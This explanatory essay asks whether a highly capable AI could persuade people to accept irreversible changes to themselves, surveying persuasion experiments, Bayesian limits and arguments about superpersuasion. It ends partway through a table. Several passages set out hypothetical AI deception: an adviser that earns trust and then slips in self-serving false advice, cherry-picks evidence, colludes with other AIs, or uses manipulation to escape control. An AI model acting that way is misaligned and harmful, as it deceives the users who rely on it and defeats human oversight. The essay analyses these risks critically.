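# Could a highly capable AI persuade people to accept far-reaching changes to themselves?

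## What is being asked, and the terms needed

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, want or do. Researchers have measured it mainly on political opinions, and in 2026 they found that the best systems change opinions more in a text conversation than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. A more speculative worry is that a far more capable system could persuade people to accept drastic and lasting changes to their bodies, brains or desires. In the extreme version, hardly anybody could refuse.

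An imagined case illustrates the question. Ruth is forty and healthy. For six years she has consulted the same AI adviser about her tax returns, her medical test results and a long quarrel with her sister, and its advice has nearly always turned out well. It now recommends a brain implant that would reduce her craving for other people's approval and make long hours of solitary work feel rewarding. Surgeons could not remove the implant without injuring her. Ruth has told friends more than once that she would never accept such an implant.

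Ruth may say yes because the adviser has been right so often, without checking its reasons. This is deference, and it can account for much of what looks like persuasion by argument. The result is also hard to judge, because the implant alters what Ruth wants. If she is glad of it a year later, that gladness comes from the person the operation produced. Such later endorsement is weaker evidence of a good decision than it would be after a knee operation.

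### What counts as a far-reaching change

A far-reaching change is a large, hard-to-reverse alteration of a person's body, brain, abilities or basic desires. Vaccination barely counts, because its effect on the immune system may last for life but it doesn't change a person's abilities or desires. Cosmetic surgery goes further because it leaves permanent scars. Brain implants and gene editing (rewriting DNA in living cells) go further still, though much depends on the details. For example, a device that steadies a tremor and that a doctor can switch off is a much smaller change than Ruth's device. The most far-reaching changes are mind uploading (the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer) and the direct rewriting of motives.

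Ruth's implant is also an enhancement, meaning a change intended to raise her capacities above their normal level. Patients often accept serious risks to escape an illness, but Ruth isn't ill. She probably also has some status quo bias, a preference for her present state simply because it is her present state. Both make her harder to persuade than a patient, so we could infer little about her from a high rate of consent to risky treatment.

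### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and trade

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication and without force. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, defines one form, rational persuasion, as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence while being open about one's goal. Ruth's adviser would do this if it showed her the trial results, including the bad ones, told her who profits from the device, and left her to think.

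Manipulation bypasses or weakens Ruth's reasoning. For example, the adviser might bring up the implant only on evenings when she is lonely. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, such as that surgeons can easily remove the implant. Manipulation can also rely on true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by recounting real, recent crashes. An adviser that told Ruth only about people who declined the implant and regretted it would be manipulating her in much the same way.

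Scholars disagree about where manipulation begins. Carroll and colleagues propose a test based on awareness. A person who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and one who knows but does not assent has been coerced, so manipulation is influence the person does not know about. This test seems too simple, because nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts them among the standard examples of manipulation. The entry groups most existing theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and it raises serious problems for each. It also gives a medical case on which ethicists disagree: patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon may choose the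 wording with that in mind.

The experiments mostly avoid this dispute because they measure any change of mind, whatever produced it. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation, but for this reason they called their main measure "persuasive efficacy".

Coercion and trade get Ruth to agree by changing what happens to her if she refuses or accepts. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual distinction between threats, which propose to make someone worse off for refusing, and offers, which propose to make them better off for complying. The implant's maker would be trading if it offered to pay off Ruth's mortgage in return for having the operation, and coercing her if it threatened to have her dismissed for refusing. Cases are harder to classify when it is unclear what "worse off" should be compared with. Suppose the company behind the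 adviser tells Ruth that she will lose access to it unless she accepts. This is a threat if she has paid for access and is entitled to it, but it looks more like an offer if her free trial was about to end anyway.

Some philosophers hold that offers can be coercive too. Joel Feinberg thought an offer was coercive when it left a person no choice except to comply or suffer something unacceptable. Kiener mentions a much-discussed example close to Ruth's situation, in which authorities offer sex offenders earlier release from prison if they consent to chemical castration, the use of drugs to suppress sexual desire.

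These distinctions matter because an offer can be impossible to refuse for reasons other than persuasion. If every employer in Ruth's trade came to insist on the implant, refusing it might ruin her, even though nobody had persuaded her of anything. That would be serious, but it wouldn't be evidence of how powerful persuasion is.

Philosophers writing on free will use "manipulation" in another sense, to mean reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. The two senses combine at the top of the scale of changes, where an ordinary conversation, honest or not, gets a person to agree to an alteration that would count as global manipulation if someone made it without asking her.

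### Three claims, and how strong a persuader each needs

People discussing this subject often confuse three claims. The out-persuasion claim is that AI changes minds more effectively than humans do. The wide-acceptance claim is that an AI could get many people to agree to drastic changes to themselves. The irresistibility claim is that almost anyone would agree, including people who, like Ruth, had firmly decided to refuse.

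A ladder of persuasive strength, which comes out of online debate about the subject, helps to keep them apart:

1. Below human. The system convinces people of well-supported points that it is explaining, and does worse than a decent salesman at most other things.
2. Ordinary human. It is about as persuasive as a determined relative.
3. Charismatic leader. It can get some people to give their lives to a cause they would never have chosen, as a few humans in history have done.
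4. Beyond any human. It either supplies millions of people with a leader fitted to each of them, or gets individuals to act far out of character by means that nobody can follow.
5. Control of any behaviour. The right words or sounds make a listener do anything the body can do.

Out-persuasion, as researchers have tested it, requires only a little more than the ordinary-human rung. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI beat every group. Most of the contest was about British policy, in chats of about 15 minutes between strangers. Winning it is impressive, but it is different from what puts a leader on the charismatic rung. Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly above that of the best human persuaders, would be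 on the rung beyond any human if it held generally.

It is harder to say how persuasive an AI would have to be to win wide acceptance, because that depends so much on the change. If people start out as opposed as Ruth is, the AI would need something like a charismatic leader's power over a great many of them at once, but ordinary salesmanship and some deference might be enough if the implant becomes safe, cheap and common.

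Irresistibility belongs near the top of the scale of persuasive ability, close to the "critical" level of persuasion that OpenAI defined in 2023 in its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. It requires slightly less than control of any behaviour, since it concerns a single decision, but it has to work on nearly everybody. Whether any system could reach that level is disputed.

An AI that out-persuades humans is not necessarily irresistible, because irresistibility requires persuading even the most stubborn listeners. If the best human persuades 10 listeners in 100 and an AI persuades 15, the AI persuades 50% more people, but 85 still refuse. Among people who initially opposed a policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large advantage, but just over half of the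 opponents were still not won over, on questions where people gave up nothing by changing their minds.

Wide acceptance of a change does not mean that the case for it is irresistible. Most people in many countries accept vaccination, but a minority refuses it year after year. Persuasion also requires getting the person to listen, so even an argument that nobody could withstand would fail with someone who stopped listening.

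### How to read an effect in percentage points

Most of the experiments measure persuasive effects in percentage points, which can mean either a shift on a 0-to-100 opinion scale or a rise in the share of people who do something.

The policy experiments illustrate the first meaning. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, talk with a persuader, and rate it again. Because ratings vary a little whenever people give them twice, a control group talked with a chatbot about an unpolitical topic instead. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, adjusted for their starting ratings. It was about 8 points for the champion debaters and 13 for the AI. Somebody who starts at 30 and moves by 13 points ends at 43, still opposed. An average can also rise because people who already agreed now agree more. Akbulut and colleagues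 therefore count people who cross the midpoint, the only change that would matter for Ruth, separately from those who only harden a view they held.

Someone can make that crossing and still not agree to an operation. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used the second meaning. In the larger of its two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Signing a petition takes a minute, so this pattern may well not carry over to implants. If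 it did, an AI would be better at getting half-willing people to have the surgery than at changing Ruth's mind.

Economists have a measure that gets closer to the irresistibility claim. The persuasion rate, as *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines it, is the share of people who act when exposed to a message among those who would not have acted without it. Write $a_1$ for the share who accept after persuasion and $a_0$ for the share who would have accepted anyway. Then, provided the message puts nobody off,

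$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

If the message does put some people off, the ratio gives only a lower bound, as Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, show. They also divide a population into people who are already persuaded, people whom the message can persuade, and people whom it cannot. Two invented towns, in each of which an AI adviser recommends an implant to everybody, show why the division matters:

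| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept anyway | 5% | 85% |
| Accept after persuasion | 15% | 95% |
| Effect in percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Persuasion rate | about 11% | about 67% |
| Refuse even after persuasion | 85% | 5% |

The effect is 10 points in both towns. Acceptance is wide in Town B mostly because people there already wanted the implant, and a third of those who did not want it still refuse it. The irresistibility claim requires a persuasion rate close to 100% in a place like Town A. An average effect cannot establish that rate without a count of the people who refused, even if the effect is large compared with a human persuader's.

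Time also matters, because persuasion can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring when the AI has changed only an opinion. But someone persuaded to get an irreversible implant benefits from the fading only if it happens before the surgery.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in an everyday setting, in which 3,160 people were recruited to use a chatbot in ordinary life. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally over eight weeks. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. One openly persuasive conversation inside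 a survey moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In everyday use, the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. An adviser like Ruth's, which she consults about nearly everything, would have far more chances, which is one reason to be careful about applying the small figure to her.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has directly tested whether an AI can persuade healthy people to accept a far-reaching change to themselves. A highly capable AI persuader does not exist yet, at least not in public, and most of the changes do not exist either. Even if both existed, the test would be unethical. No review board would approve a trial in which an AI tried to persuade people to accept irreversible implants they did not want. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements in their study of 10,101 people, because researchers cannot justify causing participants real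 harm.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind lacks a different part of Ruth's case. Theoretical arguments address the limits of persuasion but don't measure anything. Controlled experiments measure the effect of a real AI, but on opinions and small actions. Surveys cover the far-reaching changes themselves, such as implants and gene editing, but usually nobody is trying to change the respondents' answers. Historical cases include people who did accept drastic changes, but other humans persuaded them. Case reports and usage records show how AI systems affect people outside the laboratory, including through sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Without a control group, though, it is hard to tell what the system caused. Models and longer trials deal with slow influence on what people want, which may be more likely to persuade someone like Ruth than one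 overwhelming conversation. Philosophical work on consent addresses the separate question of whether her agreement would be valid if she gave it.

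## Theoretical arguments for and against persuasion that cannot be refused

The theoretical dispute is mostly about how far persuasion can go. Some people think human persuaders are nowhere near the limit of what talk can do to a listener, and expect a much more intelligent system to go far past them. Others think the listener sets the limit, so extra intelligence in the speaker soon stops helping. Hardly any of these arguments involve implants or gene editing, but Ruth's case is still a useful test of them because her refusal is firm and the stakes for her are high.

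### From greater intelligence to greater influence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known argument that AI could gain superhuman influence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom expects AI systems to be better at some skills than others, but able to use the skills they have to gain new ones. For example, a system that excels at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. If it keeps improving, it may acquire a "social manipulation superpower", which it could use to escape human control, win supporters and steer what people do. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

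The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

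Bostrom's definition compares the AI with other persuaders and leaves out the listener's resistance, so an AI could meet his definition of a "superpower" even if many people like Ruth still refused it. Bostrom was also writing about takeover, for which an AI can choose its targets. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that influencing the leaders is enough in a strict hierarchy. An AI looking for one powerful ally can try the most receptive of several hundred candidates, whereas irresistible persuasion must also work on the least receptive.

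A more mechanical argument is that the extra persuasive power would come from prediction and search. The adviser builds a model of Ruth from six years of conversations. It then drafts thousands of messages, predicts how she would respond to each, works through her likely replies as a chess program works through moves, and sends only the message with the best predicted result. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses a product of this kind, an idea Kokotajlo takes from the cryptographer Wei Dai. The user types in any conclusion and any audience, and gets back the most convincing argument.

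Search of this kind has diminishing returns, though. If the real effects of the candidate messages on Ruth follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 messages will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. Searching a thousand times more messages therefore improves the result by only about half. The adviser also can't see the real effects, so it picks the message that its model of Ruth rates highest. If those ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with the real effects, it keeps three tenths of the gain, which is about 1 standard deviation in the smaller search and 1.5 in the larger. In a long conversation the adviser can search again after every reply, so small gains may add up, though errors in its model may also accumulate.

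Better models need data. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of the GPT-3 language model, estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour, who would then report their opinions. A system trained on those conversations would learn a lot about shifting opinions but less about Ruth's decision, partly because people don't always believe what they say straight after a chat, as the essay concedes, and partly because no company can watch millions of people decide about irreversible surgery.

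The blogger Scott Alexander argues from history instead. A few people without wealth or position have won millions of devoted followers, so he thinks anyone who claims that persuasion can't get more powerful than that should give a reason. He compares such a person to an ancient Athenian who assumes that the coldest winter in Athens is the lowest possible temperature. Physicists located absolute zero through theory and careful experiment, but nobody has found a limit to persuasion in a similar way. Others add that no single leader has to appeal to everybody. If most people would be won over by at least one charismatic leader, an AI that could imitate all of those leaders would persuade most people.

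Sceptics reply that the famous cases depended heavily on circumstances. The leaders usually rose once, in a country that was already looking for someone like them, and hardly any repeated their success elsewhere. The benefit of combining their appeal also depends on how much their followings would overlap, which nobody knows. Suppose ten leaders could each win over 10% of the population. About 65% of people would fall for at least one of them if each appealed to a random tenth, but only 10% would if the same suggestible tenth fell for all ten. Alexander is right that nobody has found the upper limit of persuasion, but that doesn't show that it is high, and it would have to be very close to 100% for persuasion to be irresistible. The AI-box role-plays, in which one person plays a captive AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, add little evidence, since both players know they are dealing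 with a human.

Bengio and colleagues argue that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligent system might find very different methods that they are not prepared for. AI systems playing the board game Go similarly found strategies that the best human players had never imagined. Bengio and colleagues also compare such a system to an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's interests.

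Go is much easier for a machine than persuading Ruth. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times, while the adviser has only one Ruth and can't start again with her after a mistake. Even perfect play doesn't guarantee a win in some games. At noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can always force a draw against the best player in the world. Ruth has a similar option, because she can stop talking to the adviser. The comparison with children is also less one-sided than it looks, because being far cleverer than a three-year-old is often not enough to talk the child into wearing a coat. Parents who succeed tend to pick the child up or promise a biscuit, which is force or trade rather than persuasion.

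The Go analogy justifies some caution, since a list of known tricks can't show that Ruth is safe from unknown ones. But Bengio and colleagues don't claim that such a method would work on everyone. They expect some people to be harder to persuade than others, so a scheming AI would risk exposing part of its plan whenever it approached the wrong person. One way they suggest the AI could reduce this risk is to gain a person's trust before manipulating them.

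### Earned deference

Building trust first is the whole subject of an essay from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Its author thinks that people who imagine AI persuasion wrongly picture a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In the essay the user has every reason to believe the AI, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI gives its user a great deal of advice, and nearly all of it is good.
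2. Users who follow the advice do better than users who distrust it, because distrust costs time. People learn to follow it.
3. Colleagues, friends and officials rely on the same system, so their opinions increasingly agree with it as well.
4. One day the AI gives a piece of advice that is false and serves its own ends. Nothing marks it out from the rest, and the user accepts it for the same sensible reasons as before.

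The essay's example is a politician whose AI tries to discredit a longtime human aide. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions the aide's absences, a think-tank report criticises the aide's record, and constituents send angry emails. Much of this comes from the AI or has passed through it. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI provides the weakest it can find. The politician also remembers once ignoring the AI over an infrastructure bill, a decision followed by $40 million of emergency repairs.

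The author answers three objections. Slow adoption won't protect governments, because they are already adopting AI, including on the Pentagon's networks. People do resist beliefs that go against their interests, but here their interests mostly favour believing a useful adviser, whatever it recommends. The truth also may not prevail. Tobacco executives kept maintaining that smoking was safe long after others had tried to correct them, and the AI would also choose which corrections its user sees.

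This seems to be the best argument for great persuasive power, because it doesn't require an unknown technique or superhuman eloquence. But its conclusion is weaker than its title suggests. The author claims that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", but explicitly does not claim that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Getting Ruth to accept the implant falls somewhere between the two.

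A rough calculation shows why the implant is a harder case than the disloyal aide. Suppose one in 100 of the adviser's recommendations is bad, and an hour of checking, which costs Ruth the equivalent of $50, always exposes a bad one. On a tax question where a mistake would cost her $1,000, checking saves her $10 on average, less than it costs, so she is right not to check. If a bad implant would do damage she would pay $500,000 to avoid, the same hour saves her $5,000 on average. It therefore makes sense for Ruth to defer to the adviser on her taxes but not on brain surgery, and she can tell the two apart. The politician has no such sign that checking is worthwhile, because doubts about a colleague are common.

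But the calculation assumes that checking works. If Ruth's doctor, her sister and the websites she reads all draw on the same AI, she can consult them all and still get only one opinion. She may also have lost the habit of checking by the time she needs it.

Another problem is that the adviser's good record shows it is competent but gives Ruth almost no evidence about what it wants. A loyal adviser and one waiting for an occasion worth lying about would both have given her six good years. If she thought at the start that the adviser was 19 times as likely to be loyal as to be a patient liar, she should think exactly the same now.

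*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that an AI could keep someone persuaded over time if the person comes to trust it above other sources and returns before the effect of each conversation wears off. This would get around the fading that researchers have found after single conversations. Even so, the essay's most demanding definition of "highly competent persuasion" allows for frequent failure. It requires an AI to win this kind of trust with a probability of about one half from people who know that it may be lying to them.

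### Words, narrow channels and unpredictable brains

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that there is a low limit to what eloquence can achieve. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way". The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed. He had already granted that any intelligence can predict and manipulate only so much, though he added that nobody knows exactly what the limits are.

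Caplan didn't explain why words don't work that way, but the reason seems to be that a sentence persuades someone by connecting with something they already want or believe, and no ten words could connect anything Caplan wants or believes to suicide. That rules out a magic phrase, but Ruth's adviser isn't limited to ten words. If she talks to it for 20 minutes a day, they will have talked for 730 hours after six years. It is also recommending something that many people might come to see as an improvement, rather than asking her to die. Caplan himself takes slow influence seriously. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a normal person who follows a very biased news source for a long time will find it very hard not to absorb its outlook, even if they know about the bias.

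A more technical argument is that, for anything a person can physically do, some state of their brain would presumably make them do it, so a persuader with total control would only have to work out that state and bring it about. AI systems have roughly this kind of weakness. Researchers can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture in ways too small for people to see. Perhaps some string of words or sounds could exploit a similar weakness in a person.

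There are good reasons to doubt that an AI could produce persuasion that cannot be refused. Researchers usually find images that fool a classifier by inspecting its internal workings or by making a great many attempts, and an AI adviser can do neither with a person's brain. It sees what the person types and perhaps hears their voice, which reveals very little about some hundred trillion connections between nerve cells. Its means of influencing the person are just as limited. Brains may also be like the weather, where small measurement errors soon ruin a detailed forecast. Together, these points make it very implausible that an AI could make a person do anything it chose.

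These arguments are much weaker against the lower rungs. We can forecast that next July will be warmer than January without being able to forecast the weather on a particular day, and a supermarket can sell chocolate at the till without modelling its customers' brains. Similarly, a vast number of different brain states would lead Ruth to say "yes", and the adviser only has to make some of them more likely, without selecting a particular one. Ordinary persuaders do this every day through the same narrow channel.

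### Evolved wariness

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a reason to expect people to have some defence against persuasion. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. Speakers have always had a chance to exploit listeners, and listeners who believed everything would have lost out to those who took some care over whom and what to believe. Evolution therefore favoured what Mercier and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance, a readiness to look for signs that a speaker is incompetent or means harm.

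*Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper by McKenna, a philosopher at Liverpool, argues against the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who warns of AI "hyper-persuasion". If propaganda and marketing usually have small effects because listeners are vigilant, McKenna argues, then better technology for producing messages may not help much. Consistent with this, *Risks from AI persuasion* reports that only about 5% of Americans switched from leaning towards one major party to leaning towards the other between 2011 and 2017, despite a great deal of political advertising.

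McKenna also doubts that AI will ever be much better than people at persuasion. That draft relies on studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and later evidence undermines the doubt, at least for conversations in text. In the 2026 experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, AI systems reliably persuaded people better than human experts did. Evidently, AI can be more persuasive than humans despite people's vigilance. It is unclear how much more, and most participants who had opposed a policy still didn't support it afterwards.

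Those who think vigilance is a weak defence also argue that it depends on cues, above all whether the speaker has been right before and seems to wish the listener well. Ruth's adviser has passed both tests for six years, so healthy caution would lead her to trust it. Vigilance also makes people open to good reasons as well as closed to bad ones, which is what makes communication worthwhile. And it developed in response to human speakers, who had limited time and reputations to protect. Advertising may have weak effects because advertisers can give so little attention to any one person. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests the influence of an opinionated, charismatic spouse as a better comparison.

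Mercier's argument is strongest when a stranger wants something drastic in a hurry. Vigilance leads people to believe an adviser with a long record of good service, so here it gives Ruth little protection beyond the alarm she may feel at the recommendation itself.

### Rival persuaders

People who try to persuade someone usually have to compete with others who are trying to persuade the same person. In 2025 a writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on whether its users could persuade him to settle the market as "yes". He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and privately put the chance of giving in at about 20%. A couple of hundred people traded, and many of them tried to persuade him to choose the outcome they had bet on. They offered bribes and cat pictures and threatened him with bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off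 their own toes. One man wrote to him every day and eventually met him in person. On the last afternoon several users pledged large donations to charities, and the writer settled the market as "yes". The donations came to about $4,000.

His main lesson was that persuasion works like a thermostat, because each push from one side provoked a push from the other. If this holds generally, an AI that campaigned for implants would provoke a campaign against them, and the two would partly cancel out.

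The experiment gives that idea little support. Its only subject chose his own standard for giving in, and later admitted that being completely unpersuadable would have made the exercise pointless. He conceded only the outcome of a game. The donations were a trade, and it is hard to say how much the talk added to them. In any case, he gave in even though a whole party of traders was trying to stop him. Many social pressures also amplify a push instead of correcting it as a thermostat would. For example, when one guest presses a reluctant friend to drink, others tend to join in.

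The market was also unusual in that both sides had something to gain. In Ruth's case, the company that makes the implant profits if she accepts, but hardly anyone profits if she refuses. Rival manufacturers would argue about whose implant she should have, not whether she should have one. Timing is also unequal, because Ruth can reconsider a refusal every day for the rest of her life but can accept only once.

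Rival AI systems might be better than rival humans at countering a persuasive AI. Kokotajlo expected defences to improve along with persuasion tools, so that public reasoning would get worse but not massively worse. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is less hopeful. It argues that one AI will expose another only if doing so serves its goals and it is in a position to, and that two systems with different goals might still benefit from cooperating. Even if they did argue in front of the user, the user might come to distrust both, dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake, or move their trust from one to the other. Confusion could still be enough to protect Ruth, because someone who cannot tell which of two brilliant advisers is right about an irreversible operation has a good reason to put it off.

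Ruth could also refuse to listen to arguments. Kokotajlo quotes a suggestion that many people already see taking arguments at face value as a security risk, and instead judge whether the speaker seems to be a friend. This would protect her from clever strangers, but it would also cut her off from good advice, and it would fail if the AI seemed to be a friend.

### The limit for a listener who reasons correctly

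In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far an ideally skilled speaker could persuade a listener who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Their listener is Bayesian, which means the listener holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, evidence makes a claim more probable to the extent that the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

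In their example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants to get the verdict right. The judge begins with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but the judge knows which one it is, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would get him a conviction 30% of the time. He does better with a less accurate test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the test is positive for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 of the 100 defendants are convicted.

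No other investigation can beat 60%. The beliefs that the judge might hold afterwards have to average out to the 30% she holds now, because if she expected to become more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already. Convicting 60% of the time at a belief of 50% uses up the whole of that average:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

Now put Ruth in the judge's place. She gives a probability of 2% to the implant's being good for her, and she would accept it only if that rose to 80%. By the same reasoning,

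$$\Pr(\text{her belief ever reaches } 80\%) \le \frac{0.02}{0.8} = 0.025.$$

The adviser can't get around this by sending messages until one works, because the averaging rule covers the whole conversation, however long. If Ruth's belief is measured when she reaches 80%, or at the end if she never does, it must still average 2%. In 1,000 situations that look the same to her at the start, the implant is good for her in 20. The most successful honest scheme would convince her in all 20 of those and in 5 of the other 980. She would agree 25 times, and 20 of those decisions would be good.

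Different starting beliefs give very different limits. These are the greatest chances of acceptance, as the listener would calculate them beforehand:

| Belief at the start that the change is good | Accepts at 50% | Accepts at 80% | Accepts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2.5% | about 2.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 12.5% | about 10.5% |
| 30% | 60% | 37.5% | about 31.6% |

The limit is severe for someone as opposed as Ruth, but mild for someone who is undecided and doesn't need to be very sure before accepting. It is therefore a strong argument against persuasion that nobody could refuse, but only a weak argument against the idea that many people would accept such changes.

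Even for Ruth, 2.5% is her own estimate before the conversation starts, and the real chance may be much higher. The implant may actually be good for her, in which case honest evidence could convince her nearly every time. Such evidence could also move a whole population, since a device is about as safe for one person as for another. If trials showed they had been wrong, a million people who each started at 2% could all be convinced without being tricked, and almost none would refuse.

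Ruth may also misjudge the adviser, and earned deference is harmful when she does. At 2%, the odds against the implant being good are 49 to 1. To reach 80%, she needs odds of 4 to 1 in favour, a shift by a factor of 196. Suppose the adviser shows her three favourable studies, and she takes each to be independent and ten times as likely to appear if the implant is good as if it is bad. Together they shift the odds by a factor of 1,000, which raises her belief from 2% to about 95%. But if the adviser would have found three favourable studies whether or not the implant was good, they are not evidence for it, and she should still be at 2%. She did the arithmetic correctly but misjudged how the adviser came to show her those studies.

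Real people also make mistakes in the arithmetic that the limit assumes Ruth does not make. They count the same report again when it reaches them by another route, as the politician did with the evidence against the aide, and they respond differently to a survival rate and the equivalent death rate.

Finally, the limit applies to what Ruth believes about the implant, judged by her current standards. It doesn't cover changes in what she wants, because no averaging rule holds for desires. If years of conversation changed her desires, she might start to see the same facts as reasons to accept the implant.

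### The cost of finding the right facts

Kamenica and Gentzkow let the speaker design whatever evidence suits him. A persuader who has to make do with existing facts faces a different difficulty, which is to find the selection that works. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, puts this as a yes-or-no question. Take a set of facts $F$, a claim $E$ and a level of belief $p$. Is there a selection $R$ from $F$ such that a listener who learns just those facts will believe $E$ with probability at least $p$? In symbols, is there an $R \subseteq F$ with

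$$\pi(E \mid R) \ge p\,?$$

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though this question, known as P versus NP, is still open. The proof translates exact cover, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete, into a persuasion problem. In exact cover, the solver gets a set of items and some overlapping groups of them, and has to pick groups that together include every item exactly once. Wojtowicz turns each group into a fact, so that a selection of facts establishes the claim only when the matching groups solve the puzzle. A fast general method of persuasion would therefore also solve exact cover quickly.

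The difficulty arises because each new fact can change what all the others suggest, so a persuader can't score facts one at a time and use the best. Thirty facts allow about a billion selections, and each further fact doubles the number. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the information is public. Ruth could have read everything the adviser has read without ever putting together the case that convinces her, though she can follow it easily once she sees it.

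In the worst case, where the only method is to try every selection of facts, a computer a million times as fast can handle about 20 more facts. But the theorem shows only that some persuasion problems are this hard, and Ruth's may not be one of them. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for example when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader just has to leave out the low ones. An adviser that wanted to hide an implant's bad trials would be in about that position. A persuader also rarely needs the best possible selection. On the other hand, more computing won't help if no selection of true facts would bring Ruth to 80%.

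Wojtowicz's listener takes the reported facts at face value and revises their belief as if they had come across the facts by chance, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor chose his investigation and allows for it. The 2.5% limit protects Ruth only if she reasons like the judge and asks what the adviser would have shown her if the implant were bad.

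## Experiments on changing opinions in a single conversation

Theory doesn't settle how people respond to a speaker who can draw on an enormous number of facts, but researchers have now measured this in more than 100,000 conversations. Most were typed and lasted about fifteen minutes or less. None was about an implant, and in nearly all of them the persuader was a stranger with no record of good advice. The results therefore reflect what an AI can do by argument, largely without the deference that Ruth's adviser has earned.

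### AI against skilled humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test of AI against human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments were about ten British policy proposals, and software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control chatbot. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were commercial models (versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

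The researchers tried hard to find people who might beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against it. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and paid them for about eight hours of research on proposals they had chosen themselves. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

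| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
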